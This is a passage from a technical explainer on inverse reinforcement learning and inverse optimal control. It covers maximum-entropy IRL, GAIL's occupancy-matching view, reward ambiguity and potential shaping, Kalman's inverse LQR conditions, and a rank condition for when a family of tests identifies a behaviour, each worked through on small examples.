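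With the switch count as the only feature, the two states of the example are interchangeable, so the probability of switching is exp(θ)/(1 + exp(θ)) in both. A run has 2 discounted steps in total, so matching a discounted switch count of 2/3 requires a switching probability of 1/3. The learned reward for each switch is therefore θ = log(1/2) ≈ −0.69. The learned policy has a causal entropy of about 1.27, compared with 0.92 for "one-way".

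If we add time in state 1 as a second test, "one-way" is the only policy that matches. "One-way" never switches back from state 2, but a softmax policy always gives switching a nonzero probability. We can make that probability as small as we like by letting the weights grow without limit, but no finite weights give an exact match.

The *Primer* splits the entropy of a whole run into the randomness of the policy's actions and the randomness of the environment's transitions. Causal entropy includes only the randomness of the actions. Maximising the total would favour actions, including risky ones, simply because their outcomes are uncertain. In a deterministic environment the transitions add no randomness, so the causal entropy equals the total.

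*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to many interacting agents. It matches long-run average features and requires the learned policy to keep the expert population's distribution over states unchanged.

An expert whose choices fit a softmax policy may be fully rational rather than making random mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists get the same formula from a fully rational person who acts on information the observer can't see. Under the usual assumption about how that hidden information is distributed, the person's best choices look to the observer like softmax draws.

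### Regularised IRL as matching

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked what policy results from running IRL and then training on the reward it finds. Their answer covers the methods above as special cases. They work with a cost c, which is a reward with its sign reversed and can be any function of state and action. To prevent overfitting, they add a convex penalty ψ(c), called a regulariser.

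Their IRL step chooses the cost c that maximises

−ψ(c) + min_π [−H(π) + J_c(π)] − J_c(π_E).

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost that is low for the expert and high for other policies. The reinforcement learning step then finds the policy that minimises −H(π) + J_c(π) for that cost.

To combine the steps, write scores as sums over the occupancy measure, so that J_c(π) − J_c(π_E) = Σₛ,ₐ c(s,a)(μ_π(s,a) − μ_E(s,a)). The IRL step becomes

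max_c min_π { −H(π) + Σₛ,ₐ c(s,a)(μ_π(s,a) − μ_E(s,a)) − ψ(c) }.

Matching with maximum entropy is not a convex problem in the action probabilities, as the *Primer* notes. Ho and Ermon solve this by treating the occupancy measure as the unknown. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, and −H is strictly convex on it. The expression in braces is therefore convex in the occupancy measure and concave in c, and the order of "max" and "min" can change:

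min_π { −H(π) + max_c [Σₛ,ₐ c(s,a)(μ_π(s,a) − μ_E(s,a)) − ψ(c)] }.

The inner maximum is the definition of the convex conjugate of ψ, written ψ\*, evaluated at μ_π − μ_E. So IRL followed by reinforcement learning finds the policy that minimises

ψ\*(μ_π − μ_E) − H(π).

Strict convexity also ensures that the cost from the IRL step has only one best occupancy measure, so training on that cost must lead to the solution of the combined problem. Without entropy, there can be several. For example, a reward of −1 for each step in state 1 and −1 for each switch makes "one-way" optimal, but "always stay" and "switch once" are equally good, so reinforcement learning could return any of them.

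Each cost function c can be read as a test that measures the difference in expected cost between the learner and the expert. The conjugate ψ\* is the largest value of this difference minus a penalty ψ(c), taken over all cost functions. The choice of ψ therefore determines the test family.

If ψ is constant, every test reward carries the same penalty. Scaling up a test reward can then magnify any mismatch in occupancy without limit, so the learned policy must reproduce the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Ho and Ermon consider this impractical in large environments, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs unvisited, and exact matching would prevent the learner from ever visiting them.

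If ψ is zero for costs in a chosen class and infinite for all others, the tester can use only costs in that class. Then ψ\* is the largest gap over the class, which is the IPM when the class is closed under negation. Weighted sums of features with weight vectors of length at most 1 give Abbeel and Ng's straight-line distance. Weighted sums with non-negative weights that add up to 1 give Syed and Schapire's criterion, the learner's worst excess cost on any single feature. In both cases, the objective also includes an entropy term, whose influence shrinks as the class is scaled up.

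Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), lies between these. It allows a very broad set of costs but charges for them in a graded way. As *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) restates it, the conjugate is

ψ\*(μ_π − μ_E) = max_D { E_{π_E}[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] },

where E denotes a discounted sum along runs and the discriminator D gives each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1. D does well if it is close to 1 on the expert's pairs and close to 0 on the learner's.

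The penalty behind this formula comes from a classification loss. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general recipe. Take any strictly decreasing convex loss φ and set

ψ(c) = Σₛ,ₐ μ_E(s,a) g(c(s,a)), with g(x) = −x + φ(−φ⁻¹(−x)).

Substitute this into the definition of the conjugate. The −x in g cancels the term −c(s,a)μ_E(s,a), and writing c = −φ(z) leaves

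ψ\*(μ_π − μ_E) = −Σₛ,ₐ min_z [μ_π(s,a)φ(z) + μ_E(s,a)φ(−z)].

The sum is the smallest loss a classifier can achieve when separating the learner's data from the expert's. Minimising ψ\* makes this loss as large as possible, so the learner is trained to produce data that is hard to tell from the expert's. The logistic loss φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) gives GAIL's formula, and the corresponding cost is log(1 − D).

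For each state-action pair, the best discriminator is D(s,a) = μ_E(s,a)/(μ_E(s,a) + μ_π(s,a)). Suppose the expert is "one-way" and the learner currently follows "coin toss everywhere". Then D is 0.47 for both actions in state 1, 0.73 for staying in state 2 and 0 for switching back. The resulting reward, −log(1 − D), is 0.64, 1.30 and 0 respectively, which encourages the learner to move to state 2 and stay there. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes the full objective as the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard distance between distributions) between the two occupancy measures, minus a multiple of the entropy.

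| Regulariser ψ | Tests available | What ψ\* measures |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Every function of state and action, at no charge | Zero for equal occupancy measures (up to a constant), infinite otherwise |
| Zero on weighted sums of features with weights of length at most 1, infinite elsewhere | Abbeel and Ng's class | Straight-line distance between feature scores |
| Zero on weighted sums with non-negative weights adding up to 1, infinite elsewhere | Syed and Schapire's class | Largest excess cost on a single feature |
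| Average over the expert's data of a logistic charge | Every negative cost, at a graded charge | Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to constants |

The theorem also explains how apprenticeship learning can fail. The method must explain the expert's behaviour with a cost from a restricted class. Ho and Ermon point out that if no cost in the class explains the behaviour well, a policy trained on the recovered cost will not reproduce it.

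### Equivalence with maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is a more familiar way to fit a model to demonstrations. It chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) work out when this agrees with the min-max form of IRL. Their setting has a fixed number of steps T, no discounting, and an entropy bonus with weight β > 0.

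For a candidate reward r, let J\*(r) be the highest achievable expected total reward, including the entropy bonus. On one recorded run, the min-max loss is J\*(r) − Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ), which is how far the run's total reward falls short of J\*(r). The likelihood loss is −Σₜ log π_r(aₜ|sₜ), where π_r is the softmax policy for r.

To relate them, use the softmax rule, which now reads β log π_r(aₜ|sₜ) = Qₜ(sₜ,aₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ). Replace Qₜ by the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, and add up over the run. Most of the values cancel between neighbouring steps, which leaves

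−β Σₜ log π_r(aₜ|sₜ) = J\*(r) − Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) + Σₜ [V(next state) − expected V(next state)].

The last sum also includes the draw of the starting state. Its terms measure how much better or worse each state turned out than expected, and they average to zero over all the runs the expert could produce. With unlimited data, the min-max loss is therefore exactly β times the likelihood loss, and both methods choose the same rewards. This holds even if no reward in the class reproduces the expert.

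In a finite sample, luck usually doesn't average out, so the two methods can choose different rewards in a random environment. They still agree if the transitions and the starting state are deterministic, because then there is no luck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the min-max problem stays convex in a random environment, whereas the extra terms make the likelihood problem non-convex in general, so its solution may be hard to compute.

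The paper proves a second equivalence, which holds for finite samples in any environment. If each policy in a class with bounded log-probabilities is given the reward β log π(a|s), the policy is softmax-optimal under that reward and every state has value zero, so the luck terms vanish. Min-max IRL over these rewards is therefore the same as behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. Any benefit from IRL must come from a reward class that adds useful structure, such as linearity in a few features. The paper uses these equivalences to prove improved sample-size bounds.

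### Why the recovered reward is ambiguous

Duality may determine the policy without determining the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows this with a simple example. Any policy π that gives every action a positive probability is softmax-optimal for the reward log π(a|s), so a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly may only restate it.

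The same work shows that every other reward that explains the policy differs from this one by potential shaping. In the two-state example, the policy that switches with probability 1/3 gets a reward of log(1/3) ≈ −1.10 for switching and log(2/3) ≈ −0.41 for staying. The maximum-entropy solution was −0.69 for switching and 0 for staying. The two rewards differ by 0.41 at every step, and this difference is a shaping term with a constant potential. Maximum-entropy IRL gave only one of them because the other doesn't belong to the one-feature class.

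The choice doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the same environment, because shaping leaves the difference between any two policies' scores unchanged. It does matter when the transitions or the discount change. Recall the shaping test that gives a reward of 0.5 for switching out of state 1 and scores every policy at zero in the original environment. Suppose the switch in state 1 breaks, so that trying to leave has no effect. The test now strongly favours this pointless action, because a policy that keeps trying to leave collects 0.5 at every step, for a score of 1, while "always stay" still scores 0.

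One way to select a single reward is to fix part of it in advance. Economists often set the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that fixing the average reward in each state, under a chosen distribution over actions, makes the softmax explanation unique. The observed behaviour doesn't show whether the chosen values are right, so they have to come from other knowledge.

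GAIL's discriminator is even less informative as a final reward. If the learner matches "one-way" exactly, D is 1/2 on the three state-action pairs that the expert visits, so each earns a reward of log 2 ≈ 0.69. The fourth pair, switching back from state 2, appears in neither set of data, so its D could have any value. A new learner trained on this frozen reward would score as much by staying in state 1 forever as by copying the expert. A substantial entropy term prevents an exact match and leaves some information in D, but the discriminator is trained to provide a signal for correcting the current policy, and that signal shrinks as the policy approaches the expert's.

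Skalse and Abate argue that ambiguity in the inferred reward matters more for some purposes than for others. The reward has to reflect what the demonstrator wanted if the purpose is to learn their preferences, but for imitation it only has to help produce the right policy. They characterise the ambiguity under three models of the demonstrator: an optimal policy, a policy that maximises reward plus causal entropy, and a "Boltzmann-rational" policy, which chooses better actions more often. In each case the result depends on both the model and the behaviour.

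The model is also likely to be wrong. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future exponentially and are neutral about risk, and Skalse and Abate cite much behavioural research against both assumptions. They also cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who found experimentally that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Improving the model, however, requires some knowledge of how people depart from rationality.

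### Experts of unknown rationality

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't supply this knowledge. They describe a person by a reward R and a "planner" p, a function that turns a reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R) and tries to infer both R and p.

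For every policy π and every reward, some planner maps the reward to π. One such planner ignores its input and always returns π. So even complete knowledge of a person's policy rules out no reward. Observing the person in more environments need not help, because the planner can account for the behaviour there too. Mindermann and Armstrong combine this with an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward under which its loss compared with the optimum is at least half the largest possible loss.

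A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since a planner that ignores rewards seems contrived. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Consider a person who always stays. Three short explanations fit:

- The person ignores rewards, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The person greedily maximises immediate reward, and staying earns 1.
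- The person greedily minimises immediate reward, and staying earns −1.

Each degenerate explanation is only slightly longer than a description of the policy. Any correct explanation has to produce the policy, so none can be much shorter than that description. A realistic account of human biases and values would contain more detail, and Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it would usually be longer. A preference for simplicity would then favour the degenerate explanations.

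We can't use simplicity to determine the direction of a person's preferences either. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, then so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input and then applies p. Reversing two signs takes very little extra code, so describing a person as pursuing a goal imperfectly is about as simple as describing them as pursuing the opposite goal with the reverse biases.

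The results about simplicity, unlike the one-line proof, depend on the programming language, since an artificial language could give the realistic explanation a very short code. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore limit these results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, and they concede that there is no settled definition of "reasonable". They also observe that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about planners or rewards that behaviour alone doesn't provide.

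The impossibility result doesn't rule out matching the expert, because a policy with the expert's occupancy measure gets the same score as the expert whether the reward is R or −R. Syed and Schapire's method for beating the expert, however, requires the signs of the rewards, which can't be determined from the demonstrations alone.

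## What does inverse optimal control show about quadratic tests?

Control theorists were inferring goals from behaviour decades before Ng and Russell formalised inverse reinforcement learning. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba started from an optimal policy and the equations that constrain it and, in some simple cases, found the criteria that lead to that policy. Rudolf Kalman studied the same problem for linear systems with quadratic costs in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964).

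In Kalman's setting the state x and the control u are lists of real numbers, such as the position and speed of a cart and the force on it. The state changes according to dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices, and the controller tries to minimise

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt.

The matrix Q penalizes the state for being away from zero, and R penalizes control. The state term is never negative, and the control term is positive for any nonzero control. Minimizing this cost is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, and the best control law is linear, u = −Kx, where the matrix K is the gain. Kalman reversed the problem by asking whether a given gain is optimal for some quadratic cost.

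### Kalman's return-difference condition

Kalman answered the question for systems with a single control signal. Imagine cutting the feedback loop where the control enters the plant (the system under control) and feeding in a sine wave of frequency ω. The plant responds, the control law reacts to the response, and a signal comes back to the other side of the cut. The return difference is the injected signal minus the returned one. Kalman's condition is that it must be at least as large as the injected signal:

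|1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B| ≥ 1 for every frequency ω.

Under technical conditions on the plant and the law, a gain that returns the state to zero is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when it satisfies this inequality. Feedback divides any disturbance at the input by the return difference, so an optimal law never amplifies such a disturbance at any frequency.

One direction of the proof is short. Set R = 1. The optimal gain is K = BᵀP, where the matrix P solves the Riccati equation

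AᵀP + PA − KᵀK + Q = 0.

Write v = (iωI − A)⁻¹B for the plant's response to the sine wave. Adding and subtracting iωP in the Riccati equation, then multiplying by v on the right and its conjugate transpose v\* on the left, gives

|1 + Kv|² = 1 + v\*Qv.

The last term is the price that Q puts on the response, so it can't be negative.

The condition rules out some control laws that stabilise the plant. For the unstable scalar plant dx/dt = x + u, any gain K above 1 brings the state back to zero, but the squared return difference is (ω² + (K−1)²)/(ω² + 1), which is at least 1 only if K is at least 2. A gain of 1.5 therefore stabilises the plant but minimises no objective of this kind. Starting from x = 1, it gives ∫x² dt = 1 and ∫u² dt = 2.25, whereas a gain of 2 gives 0.5 and 2. The state decays more slowly under the lower gain, so the law ends up using more control as well, and no choice of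 weights can make it the better law. A gain of 3 is optimal when the weight on x² is 3 times the weight on u².

With several controls, the inequality is no longer enough. In *A complete solution to the inverse problem of optimal control*, Fujii and Narazaki (1982) added a geometric condition that, together with the return difference, completely characterises optimality. They also gave a procedure for finding all the quadratic costs that a given law minimises. Fujii and Narazaki (1984) then used the geometric condition to explain how the problem differs between one control and several.

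### Finding a cost with matrix inequalities

Kalman's condition determines whether a cost exists, but an engineer usually wants the cost itself. Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, credit Boyd and colleagues with formalising Kalman's work. If the plant and the control law are known, the engineer can recover a cost by solving a linear matrix inequality (LMI). An LMI requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive semidefinite, meaning its quadratic form is never negative.

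The method is easiest to see in discrete time, where the next state is x′ = Ax + Bu. Let F = A − BK be the matrix that moves the state forward under the given law. The law is optimal if there are matrices P, Q and R with

P = Q + KᵀRK + FᵀPF and (R + BᵀPB)K = BᵀPA,

where P and Q are positive semidefinite and R is positive definite. The first equation defines xᵀPx as the total cost from state x onwards, and the second requires that no small change to the control lowers that cost. In ordinary LQR design K is unknown, and these equations are nonlinear. Here K is known, so they are linear in P, Q and R, and standard convex solvers can search for a solution.

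For the plant x′ = 0.5x + u with K = 0.25 and R = 1, the second equation becomes 0.25(1 + P) = 0.5P, so P = 1, and the first then gives Q = 0.875. A gain of 0.25 is therefore optimal for the cost 0.875x² + u². For K = 0.75, the second equation gives P = −3, which isn't allowed, so no cost of this form makes that gain optimal.

The same example shows that Kalman's inequality doesn't carry over unchanged to discrete time. For a signal that changes sign at every step, the return difference at the optimal gain of 0.25 is 1.25/1.5 ≈ 0.83, which is below 1. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives a separate criterion for discrete-time systems with one control.

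Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, use the matrix equations to obtain a controller with a stability guarantee. They estimate K and F from expert data by least squares, choose R, and solve for P and Q. Their theorem states that any solution reproduces the expert's gain and that this gain stabilises the plant. It assumes that the expert minimises a quadratic cost on an identical plant and that the estimates of K and F are exact. If the estimates are inexact, the equations may have no solution. As printed, the theorem uses a strict matrix inequality, but the Riccati equation holds only at the inequality's boundary, so the result needs the non-strict version.

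Nguyen and Dao also consider an expert whose plant differs from the learner's. The gain that reproduces the expert's motion on the learner's plant may then not be optimal for any standard cost. In their example, there are two state variables, and each halves at every step without control. The control affects only the first variable, but the control law depends only on the second. This law could be optimal only if the first variable carried no future cost, and then there would be no reason to use the control.

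They remedy this by letting the cost include products of state and control. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that, with these cross terms, every stabilising gain in discrete time is optimal for some positive-definite quadratic cost. The gain of 0.75, for instance, is optimal for (u + x)² + 0.875x². To check this, take x² as the future cost and minimise (u + x)² + 0.875x² + (0.5x + u)² over u. The minimum is at u = −0.75x, and its value is x², as assumed.

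We learn almost nothing about a stabilising linear law from knowing that it is optimal if the quadratic cost can include cross terms between state and control. The cost (u + Kx)² makes the law u = −Kx optimal for any gain K because it penalises only departures from that law. Similarly, the reward log π(a|s) can rationalise a softmax policy π by restating it. Kalman's question is not trivial because he allowed only costs with separate penalties on state and control.

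### Which costs remain indistinguishable

Even a perfectly observed control law does not uniquely determine the cost, because multiplying all the cost matrices by the same positive number leaves the gain unchanged (*Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, 2025). The paper therefore divides the inverse problem according to what the observer already knows. For example, an observer who knows the state cost may look for the control cost, and one who knows the control cost may look for the running and final state costs.

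Potential shaping creates a second ambiguity. Yu and colleagues study control up to a deadline T, with a final cost x(T)ᵀHx(T) added to the running cost. If there are fewer controls than state variables, some nonzero symmetric matrix S satisfies SB = 0. For any number τ, replacing Q with Q + τ(AᵀS + SA) and H with H − τS changes the total cost by −τx(0)ᵀSx(0), whatever the controller does.

For a cart with position s and speed v, where the force directly changes only the speed, this means adding 2τsv to the running cost and subtracting τs² from the final cost. As with any potential shaping, the changes cancel except for a term that depends on the starting position. If Q is positive definite, a negative τ close enough to zero gives another valid cost with the same optimal law.

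Replanning adds further ambiguity. A receding-horizon controller plans several steps ahead, applies only the first action and then plans again. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) expresses identifiability as a system of polynomial equations in the cost parameters and the hidden part of each plan. If the system has finitely many solutions, a computer can list them and check whether there is only one. If it has infinitely many, a continuum of objectives explains the same actions.

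The paper gives an exact analysis of one case in which a continuum of costs fits the same behaviour. The observer knows the quadratic weights, but the cost also contains unknown linear terms qᵀx + rᵀu. These terms affect the first action only by adding a constant offset, which has one entry per control. The offset can't determine both q and r, because r alone has as many entries as the offset and q adds one more per state variable. If only one of them is unknown, whether the offset determines it depends on the rank of the matrix that maps it to the offset.

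### Recovering the plant and the cost together

Yu and colleagues prove that, under stronger assumptions, an observer can recover the cost and the plant even when both are unknown. Their method collects several runs and arranges the states at time t as the columns of a matrix X(t) and the controls as the columns of U(t). If the starting states point in enough different directions, the gain at each time is

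K(t) = −U(t)X(t)ᵀ(X(t)X(t)ᵀ)⁻¹.

The runs also determine A − BK(t), the matrix that governs how the state moves under the law. If the gain were constant, many pairs of A and B would give the same matrix. But under a deadline, the optimal gain can change over time while A and B stay fixed, so B can be found from how the matrix changes with the gain, and then A. Any change in the gain is enough when there is one control, but with several, the gain has to vary in every control direction.

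To make the cost unique, Yu and colleagues fix the scale of R and assume that H is a known multiple of Q. This excludes the shaped costs in the cart example, where the final cost changes by a multiple of s² and the running cost by a multiple of sv, so the two don't stay proportional. They also require a computable index to be positive, which means no other change to the normalised cost leaves the optimality equations satisfied. If the true Q is positive definite, this condition is also necessary for uniqueness.

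The identifiability theorem assumes noise-free runs from an exactly optimal controller. Yu and colleagues also show that their estimates converge to the true values under measurement noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, although the error bounds grow quickly as any of their indices approaches zero. The assumption about H seems harder to justify, because an observer who doesn't know the expert's cost will rarely know the exact ratio between its final and running parts.

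Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend results on reward identifiability to continuous states and actions for experts who also value entropy. Their theorem assumes bounded rewards, but a quadratic cost grows without limit as the state moves away from zero, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a linear system with Gaussian noise.

### Using quadratic costs as tests

Suppose the test family contains every quadratic function of x and u, and each score is the average value of the test over a long run. Control problems that run indefinitely often use this average instead of the discounted sum.

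Any quadratic test has the form xᵀMx + 2uᵀNx + uᵀRu. Write Σ_xx for the long-run average of xxᵀ, Σ_ux for that of uxᵀ and Σ_uu for that of uuᵀ. The score is then

tr(MΣ_xx) + 2 tr(NᵀΣ_ux) + tr(RΣ_uu),

where "tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. These averages are the joint second moments of state and control. They determine the score on every quadratic test, and conversely the scores determine every entry of the three matrices. With n state variables and m controls, (n+m)(n+m+1)/2 tests are enough to compute all the others.

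If the expert follows a linear law u = −Kx, multiplying by xᵀ and averaging gives Σ_ux = −KΣ_xx. So, if Σ_xx is invertible,

K = −Σ_ux Σ_xx⁻¹.

Yu and colleagues and Nguyen and Dao use the same calculation to estimate the gain, but with sums over recorded data in place of long-run averages. They recover the law from second moments before searching for a cost, and this step doesn't require the expert to be optimal. If Σ_xx isn't invertible, the state never moves in some direction, and the scores don't determine how the law would respond to movement in that direction.

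### A scalar example

Add random noise w with mean zero and variance 1 to the earlier plant, so that x′ = 0.5x + u + w. The noise is independent from step to step. Under u = −Kx the next state is (0.5 − K)x + w, so in the long run the mean of x² satisfies

E[x²] = (0.5 − K)²E[x²] + 1, which gives E[x²] = 1/(1 − (0.5 − K)²).

The other two scores follow from u = −Kx.

| Gain K | Mean x² | Mean u² | Mean xu | −(mean xu)/(mean x²) |
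|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.067 | 0.067 | −0.267 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.067 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.75 |

Gains of 0.25 and 0.75 both give a mean x² of 16/15, so a test based only on x² can't separate them. With the smaller gain, a quarter of the state carries over to the next step. With the larger, a quarter carries over with its sign reversed. If the noise is Gaussian, the state has the same normal distribution under both gains, so no test of the current state alone can separate them, even if it isn't quadratic. Adding u² to the family does separate them, because mean u² is about 0.067 for the smaller gain and 0.6 for the larger.

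The two tests x² and u² also determine the third score. In the long run x′ has the same mean square as x, so squaring the plant equation and averaging gives

E[xu] = 0.75E[x²] − E[u²] − 1.

This holds for any policy that settles into a steady state with finite second moments, including nonlinear policies. The redundancy comes from potential shaping with the potential x², so an observer who knows the plant can drop the test xu. For a controllable plant with n state variables and m controls, the same argument reduces the number of required tests to nm + m(m+1)/2.

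The table also shows why the earlier search found no cost for the gain of 0.75. That gain has the same mean x² as 0.25 and a larger mean u², so any cost that weights x² and u² separately, with a positive weight on u², ranks it below 0.25. If the weight on u² is negative, the order can reverse. Under the cost 3.375x² − u², the gain of 0.75 has an average cost of 3.6 − 0.6 = 3, compared with about 3.53 for 0.25, and 0.75 is optimal. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* allows costs whose quadratic forms can take either sign. It estimates their parameters by convex optimisation and proves that the estimates converge to the true values as data accumulate.

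Matching an expert on the tests x² and u² requires no assumption about the signs of the cost weights. If the expert's gain is 0.75, the two scores identify that control law, even though it doesn't minimize any weighted sum of x² and u² with a positive weight on u².

### When a nonlinear law passes

Quadratic tests depend only on second moments, so any law, even a nonlinear one, passes them all if it has the same second moments as the expert's. Whether such a law can differ from the expert's depends on the expert.

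Suppose the expert follows u = −Kx exactly. The function (u + Kx)² is a quadratic test on which the expert scores zero, so a learner that matches this score must choose u = −Kx at every step with probability one.

When the expert is noisy, a learner can differ from it in more ways and still pass the quadratic tests. Suppose the noise w is Gaussian and the expert uses u = −0.25x + e, where e is independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.04. A deterministic learner uses −0.25x plus a push of size 0.2, which points towards zero when the state is within a distance c of zero and away from zero when the state is further out. This learner corrects small errors more strongly than the expert does on average, and large errors more weakly.

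The square of the extra push is always 0.04, the same as the variance of the expert's noise. If c is about 1.2, the inward and outward pushes balance, so the extra push is uncorrelated with the state. The two policies then have the same mean x² (about 1.11), mean u² (about 0.11) and mean xu (about −0.28). The formula for K therefore gives 0.25 for both, although only the expert's average response is linear. A fourth-power test separates them, because the mean of (u + 0.25x)⁴ is 0.0048 for the expert and 0.0016 for the learner.

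## When is a test family rich enough to identify a behaviour?

Two different policies can score the same on every quadratic test, as in the last control example. A test family identifies the expert's behaviour if every policy that matches the expert's score on every test in the family also has the expert's occupancy measure.

If a designer only wants the learner to perform as well as the expert, the class only has to contain the expert's objective, which is Swamy and colleagues' weaker condition. If the class identifies the behaviour, the learner also performs as well as the expert on rewards outside the class. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, we can use linear algebra to check whether a class identifies the behaviour.

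### The polytope of occupancy measures

An occupancy measure has no negative entries, and its entries have to balance. The discounted time in a state s′ equals the contribution from starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other steps:

Σₐ μ(s′,a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) μ(s,a).

Here ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. Conversely, every non-negative solution of these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, by a textbook theorem cited in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023).

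To recover the policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / Σₐ′ μ(s,a′).

The division is impossible in a state that the policy never visits. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) makes all actions equally likely there and notes that this choice is arbitrary. So even a complete set of scores identifies a policy only in the states it visits.

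The conditions are linear and the entries add up to 1/(1−γ), so the occupancy measures form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* proves that the polytope's corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that every other point is a mixture of corners. They start with any policy and pick a deterministic policy that uses only actions the first policy uses. From the first policy's occupancy measure, they subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's occupancy measure that leaves no entry negative. At least one entry falls to zero, so the remainder, after rescaling, belongs to a policy that uses fewer actions. Repeating this eventually leaves a deterministic policy. For "coin toss everywhere" in the two-state example, the procedure gives "always stay" with probability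 3/8, "switch once" with probability 1/4 and "always switch" with probability 3/8.

The occupancy measure in that example has four entries, and the two balance equations leave two of them free. If b is the discounted number of switches out of state 1 and d is the discounted number of switches back, then

μ(1, stay) = 2 − 2b + d and μ(2, stay) = b − 2d.

Since no entry can be negative, the pairs (b, d) fill a triangle. Its corners are (0, 0) for "always stay", (1, 0) for "switch once" and (4/3, 2/3) for "always switch".

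In general, an occupancy measure has |S||A| entries and satisfies |S| balance equations, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. If some policy can reach every state, the polytope of occupancy measures therefore has |S|(|A|−1) dimensions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this count and shows that the occupancy measures extend in all of these dimensions.

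### The rank condition

Suppose two policies have the same score on every test. Let δ be the difference between their occupancy measures. Each test f then satisfies

Σₛ,ₐ f(s,a) δ(s,a) = 0.

Both occupancy measures satisfy the balance equations with the same starting probabilities. If we subtract one set of equations from the other, the starting probabilities cancel. Multiplying the equation for each state by a number Φ(s) and adding up gives

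Σₛ,ₐ (Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]) δ(s,a) = 0,

where the expectation is over the next state s′. The expression in brackets is a potential-shaping reward with its sign reversed. So δ is orthogonal to every test and to every shaping term. If the tests and shaping terms together span the whole space of rewards, only δ = 0 satisfies all these equations, and the two occupancy measures are equal.

The converse holds when every state is reachable. If the tests and shaping terms don't span the space, some nonzero δ is orthogonal to all of them. A policy that gives every action a positive probability has an occupancy measure μ whose entries are all positive. For small enough ε > 0, both μ + εδ and μ − εδ are non-negative and satisfy the balance equations, so they are the occupancy measures of two different policies with the same scores.

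If every state is reachable, a family of tests separates all occupancy measures exactly when the tests and the shaping terms Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] together span the space of rewards on state-action pairs.

The shaping terms have |S| dimensions, because a nonzero potential always gives a nonzero shaping term. At the state where |Φ| is largest, γE[Φ(s′)] is smaller in size than Φ(s), so the two can't cancel. The space of rewards has |S||A| dimensions, so the family needs at least |S|(|A|−1) tests. For a grid with 100 cells and four moves, that is 300 tests.

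Skalse and Abate reach the same number by counting the dimensions of the reward space. They let a reward depend on the next state, so the space has |S|²|A| dimensions. Removing the directions that don't change any comparison between policies leaves |S|(|A|−1). With two states and two actions, this reduces eight dimensions to two.

One choice of tests always reaches the minimum. Pick a default action in each state and use one test for each of the other actions in each state, which counts how often the policy takes it there. If two policies agree on all these tests, they can differ only in how often they take the default actions. The balance equations then give

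δ(s′) = γ Σₛ P(s′|s, default) δ(s),

where δ(s) is the difference for the default action in s. Moving along transitions can't increase the total size of δ, and the discount shrinks it, so δ has to be zero. The argument works for every transition rule, so a designer can use these tests without knowing how the environment responds to actions.

### Checking the rank in the two-state example

With two states and two actions, the minimum is 2 × (2−1) = 2 tests. The table lists the two familiar tests and two shaping terms that span all other shaping terms.

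| Reward | (1, stay) | (1, switch) | (2, stay) | (2, switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in state 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
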